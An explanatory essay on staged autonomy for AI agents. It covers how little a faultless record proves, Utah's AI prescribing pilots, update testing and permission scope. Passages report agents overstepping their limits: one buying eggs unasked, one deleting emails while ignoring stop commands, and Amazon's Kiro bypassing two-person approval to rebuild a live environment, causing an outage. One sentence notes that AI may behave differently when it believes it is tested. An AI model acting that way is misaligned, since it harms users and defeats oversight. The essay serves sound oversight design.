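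If attention is best at the start, two months of approving every draft may be a poor use of Ruth's time. A shorter stage with planted errors and immediate feedback would probably teach her more per draft. She could then review a small random sample of replies, including those the agent sends without her approval, for as long as it runs. Omar could review a sample of his sent folder in the same way from the first morning.

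## What success at one level shows about the next

Suppose Ruth stays alert and catches every error in her agent's drafts. She then knows exactly how it has done at the lowest level, but she still has to judge how it will do at the next. The agent's record may be a poor guide, either because it contains too few cases or because the work changes at the next level.

### What a faultless record rules out

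If an agent fails at a rate p, and each failure is independent of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a faultless record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Successes in a row, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3% |
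| 500 | 0.6% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But an agent that gets 2 percent of drafts wrong has a 13 percent chance of producing 100 good ones in a row. At 50 drafts a week, Ruth would need more than eleven years to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

Omar's price quotes show how slow this can be. His one-minute check is worth doing as long as more than about 0.33 percent of quotes are wrong. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is lower than that, he needs about 900 correct quotes in a row, which takes almost three and a half years at five a week. He could reasonably stop checking sooner if he had other evidence that the agent was good at quoting prices.

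The formula also assumes that the reviewer notices every failure. If Ruth catches only a third of them, the limit after 100 apparently good drafts is about 9 percent instead of 3.

One good reply to a kind of email doesn't show that an agent will handle the next one well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran 15 models five times on each task and found that agents able to solve a task often failed when they tried it again. Many were also sensitive to how the instructions were worded. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and later ones may be more consistent.

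### Utah's acne pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three stages. At first, two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The system then prescribes by itself, and physicians review its decisions weekly. In the last stage, they review a monthly sample of at least 10 percent, plus any case involving an adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

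According to company figures in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the first stage covers 100 patients and the second up to 500. To advance, the system needs 95 percent agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written state approval. News reports differ on how often physicians review cases. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), for example, describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

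If the first 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, and even after 500 such patients it could be as high as 0.6 percent. A system that seriously harmed one patient in a thousand would have about a 90 percent chance of completing a first stage of 100 patients without an incident. That stage can therefore reveal that a system is dangerous, but it can't show that serious harm is rare.

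That may be acceptable for mild acne. The system can't prescribe oral drugs, and it has to turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne. The agreement target is also fairly loose. If physicians disagree with 5 of 100 prescriptions, the long-run disagreement rate could be about 10 percent, although some disagreements may only be about which of two suitable creams to prescribe.

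In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the company's chief medical adviser says it had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases before the pilot began. If those cases resembled the pilot's patients, they would give a much better estimate of the system's error rate than the first 100 prescriptions can. The first stage would then mainly test what the earlier cases may have missed, such as how patients use the app at home.

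Sampling adds information slowly. Suppose the system eventually writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets six wrong. A 10 percent sample would miss all six a little more than half the time. The extra reviews of adverse events would help only if somebody noticed and reported the harm.

One strength of the pilot is that only the physicians' review changes between stages. The system always chooses from the same preapproved treatments for the same condition. Success in the first stage is therefore quite good evidence about the next, within the limits of the sample size. Ruth's agent, by contrast, changes tasks, going from drafting replies to sending them and then to cancelling meetings.

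The pilot calibrates the regulator's confidence more than the patient's. The company reports to the state every month, and the physicians who review prescriptions see many cases. A patient who signs up in the third stage gets an autonomous system from the first use, much as Omar did, and can judge it only by their own treatment. That patient can sensibly rely on the state's judgement, but has not seen the system work under supervision.

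Utah has already changed how it counts cases in an earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes a plan for physicians to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If there were no failures, the upper bound on the estimated failure rate would be 1.2 percent after the first group and 0.24 percent after both.

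Doctronic could originally seek to advance after 250 prescriptions in total. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, each group of medications must now reach 250 separately. This is an improvement because 250 prescriptions spread evenly over five groups would have given each group only 50 cases, and a faultless record in 50 cases is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 5.8 percent.

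About three months into that pilot, physicians were still authorizing every renewal. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that nobody had reported a serious safety incident but that it was too early to draw firm conclusions.

### How the work changes

Ruth can learn little from good drafts about whether the agent knows when to send them. Suppose it writes an accurate quote for a client, and she holds it for a day because a colleague is about to change the price. She then sends it unedited. Her record shows a success, although an agent working alone would have sent the quote too early. While she approves drafts, Ruth also decides whether to reply at all, whom to copy and whether to call instead. The agent may never have made any of these decisions.

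Longer chains of action make a short record even less informative. If Ruth has seen n good drafts and no bad ones, the corresponding limit on the chance of at least one failure in a chain of k messages is

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

For 100 drafts and an exchange of ten messages, the limit is about 26 percent. The formula assumes errors are independent, but one wrong message can easily cause another. If the agent mistakenly promises a report by Friday, its next email may build on that promise.

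Small errors also matter more when nobody corrects them. Ruth can fix a wrong meeting date in a draft in a few seconds, but if the agent sends it uncorrected, two people may turn up on different days. If she fixes such errors without recording them as corrections, she will overestimate how well the agent works without her.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 reported incidents and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred at both low and high autonomy, but often took different forms. At low autonomy, the problem was more often a wrong answer that a person could reject, while at high autonomy the agent had more often already changed a file, spent money or affected someone else.

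A journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen. Another agent began deleting a user's Gmail inbox and ignored her repeated commands to stop. It had permanently deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. A third agent, while exploring a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

These findings partly support the premise. If the same kinds of failure occur at every level, Ruth may learn what to look for from mild examples. An unrequested promise in a draft could warn her that the agent might later make an unrequested booking. But the incidents involved many systems, and Wang and colleagues did not follow any one agent as it gained autonomy. They also warn that reported incidents don't show how common each failure is. Because they used only two levels of autonomy, their analysis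 can't distinguish between Ruth's three steps.

The agent also has to meet a higher standard when it works alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that an agent with a 90 percent success rate may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system if its failures are unpredictable. So Ruth could be right to value the agent's drafts but still not let it send them.

An AI system may also act differently when it takes itself to be tested, so good behaviour under supervision may not continue without it.

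### When an update changes the agent

A model update can invalidate the agent's record even if Ruth's permissions and emails stay the same, because 500 successes with the old model are, strictly speaking, a different system's record. The new model may be better on average but worse at something Ruth relies on, such as noticing that a client has changed the time zone. Changes around the agent can have a similar effect, for instance if the calendar software starts to present dates differently.

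*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to show people what an update has changed. Its 280 participants trained an agent to play a simple game in which it collected coloured balls and avoided lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected its moves. The system then proposed the ready-made version of the agent that best matched their corrections. The researchers had warned participants that updates could make the agent worse.

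There were four conditions:

- **No demonstration:** participants read that the agent had been updated, and the new version took over automatically.
- **Same board:** they saw the old and new versions play the board on which they had just given feedback.
- **Random board:** they saw both versions play a randomly chosen board.
- **Largest difference:** they saw both versions play a board on which their scores differed most.

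Participants in the last three groups could accept or reject each update. The researchers judged these choices by comparing how well the two versions performed across 18 boards.

People who saw the largest difference made the best choices overall. When an update made the agent worse, they chose correctly 72.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.0 percent for people who saw the same board, which is below the 50 percent expected by chance. The second group had watched the agent improve where they had corrected it, and often missed that it had become worse elsewhere.

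The same-board demonstration did work better when people only had to judge that board. When the update improved play there, 89.8 percent of their choices were correct, compared with 77.7 percent in the largest-difference group. People who saw the same board also felt they better understood how their feedback had changed the agent. This is a warning for Ruth, who might correct the agent's replies to one client, see those replies improve, and assume that the rest have improved too.

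After the fifth round, participants chose whether they or the agent should play for a bonus. The largest-difference group chose the agent most often, significantly more than the random-board group but only marginally more than the other two. It was also the only group in which people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves. This is modest evidence that the group's reliance was better calibrated, which matters more than its higher rate of delegation.

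The largest-difference group also ended up with better agents than the group that saw no demonstration, but that comparison is weaker evidence because the no-demonstration group couldn't reject bad updates. The experiment used a simple game and measured delegation only once, so the size of the benefit may not carry over to email.

The method could still work for Ruth. Before an update, the software could run both versions on last month's emails and show her the replies that differ in substance, such as in price, date or recipient. She would have to decide which reply was better, since email has no score like the one in the game. If the versions agreed on nearly everything, she would have some reason to keep relying on the old version's record. If they disagreed about prices, she could go back to approving quotes without also going back to approving meeting times.

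### Authority that spreads

An agent can also use its authority for work that nobody had in mind when they granted it. Wang and colleagues call this "overextension of delegated authority" and found it in 44 of their 695 incidents, 28 of them at high autonomy. A permission stays in force after its original purpose or conditions have changed, and nobody renews it, narrows it or takes it back.

The main example is Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, an AWS engineer assigned it to fix a bug. Kiro inherited the engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the two-person approval rule for changes to live systems. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, and a service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours. AWS tightened its review requirements afterwards.

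Kiro had this access because the engineer needed it for their own job, not because the agent had built up a good record. The agent then used it for a decision that the engineer never made. The case is therefore better evidence of poorly designed permissions than of people trusting an agent too much. It still matters for staged autonomy, because a promotion is safe only if the new permission matches the work that the agent has shown it can do.

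The problem can also arise without a dramatic failure. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored copies of code from more than 20,000 GitHub repositories after their owners made them private or deleted them. Ruth might similarly give her agent access to her calendar so that it can book meetings. Months later, it could use that access in a way she had never considered, such as telling a client that she is unavailable because of a medical appointment.

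### Permissions per task, with an end date

Advocates of staging can reply that these are arguments against broad, permanent promotions. An agent could earn permission for each task separately, as in the Digital Apprentice, and lose it after a set time. Ruth might let it move internal meetings for three months but still approve price quotes herself. The permission could also lapse whenever the agent gets a new model or tool.

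Utah's pilots already work partly like this. Each agreement covers one company, one product and a defined set of tasks, for an initial term of at most 12 months. The permission then ends unless the Utah Office of AI Policy extends it, which the office can do up to twice, for 12 months each time.

Judging each kind of work by its own record addresses much of the problem. The evidence is more relevant, but there is less of it, so the estimate is less precise. If Ruth divides 500 faultless replies equally among ten kinds of work, she has 50 of each. The upper limit on the failure rate is then 5.8 percent for each kind, compared with 0.6 percent for all 500 together. She could combine tasks that are likely to fail for the same reasons, such as moving a meeting and confirming one, but some rare tasks may never produce enough replies to justify a promotion.

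End dates also won't help if approval fatigue turns renewals into a formality. A good renewal request would show Ruth what the agent has done with the permission since she last granted it, including anything it did for the first time.

Neither change would necessarily have prevented the Kiro outage. The engineer's access was presumably still valid, and the task was current. The agent needed its own, narrower permissions and a rule that it could not stand in for either of the two people required to approve a change.

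A separate record for each task doesn't remove the difference between drafting and sending, either. Ruth can narrow the gap by using shadow mode to record when the agent would have sent each reply, so that she learns something about its timing before letting it act. She still wouldn't see how it handles its own mistakes in a longer exchange.

She can find that out only by letting the agent send some messages itself. It makes sense to start with messages that can do little harm, such as those to colleagues who know about the trial. Each promotion still gives the agent immediate autonomy over the work that is new at that level.
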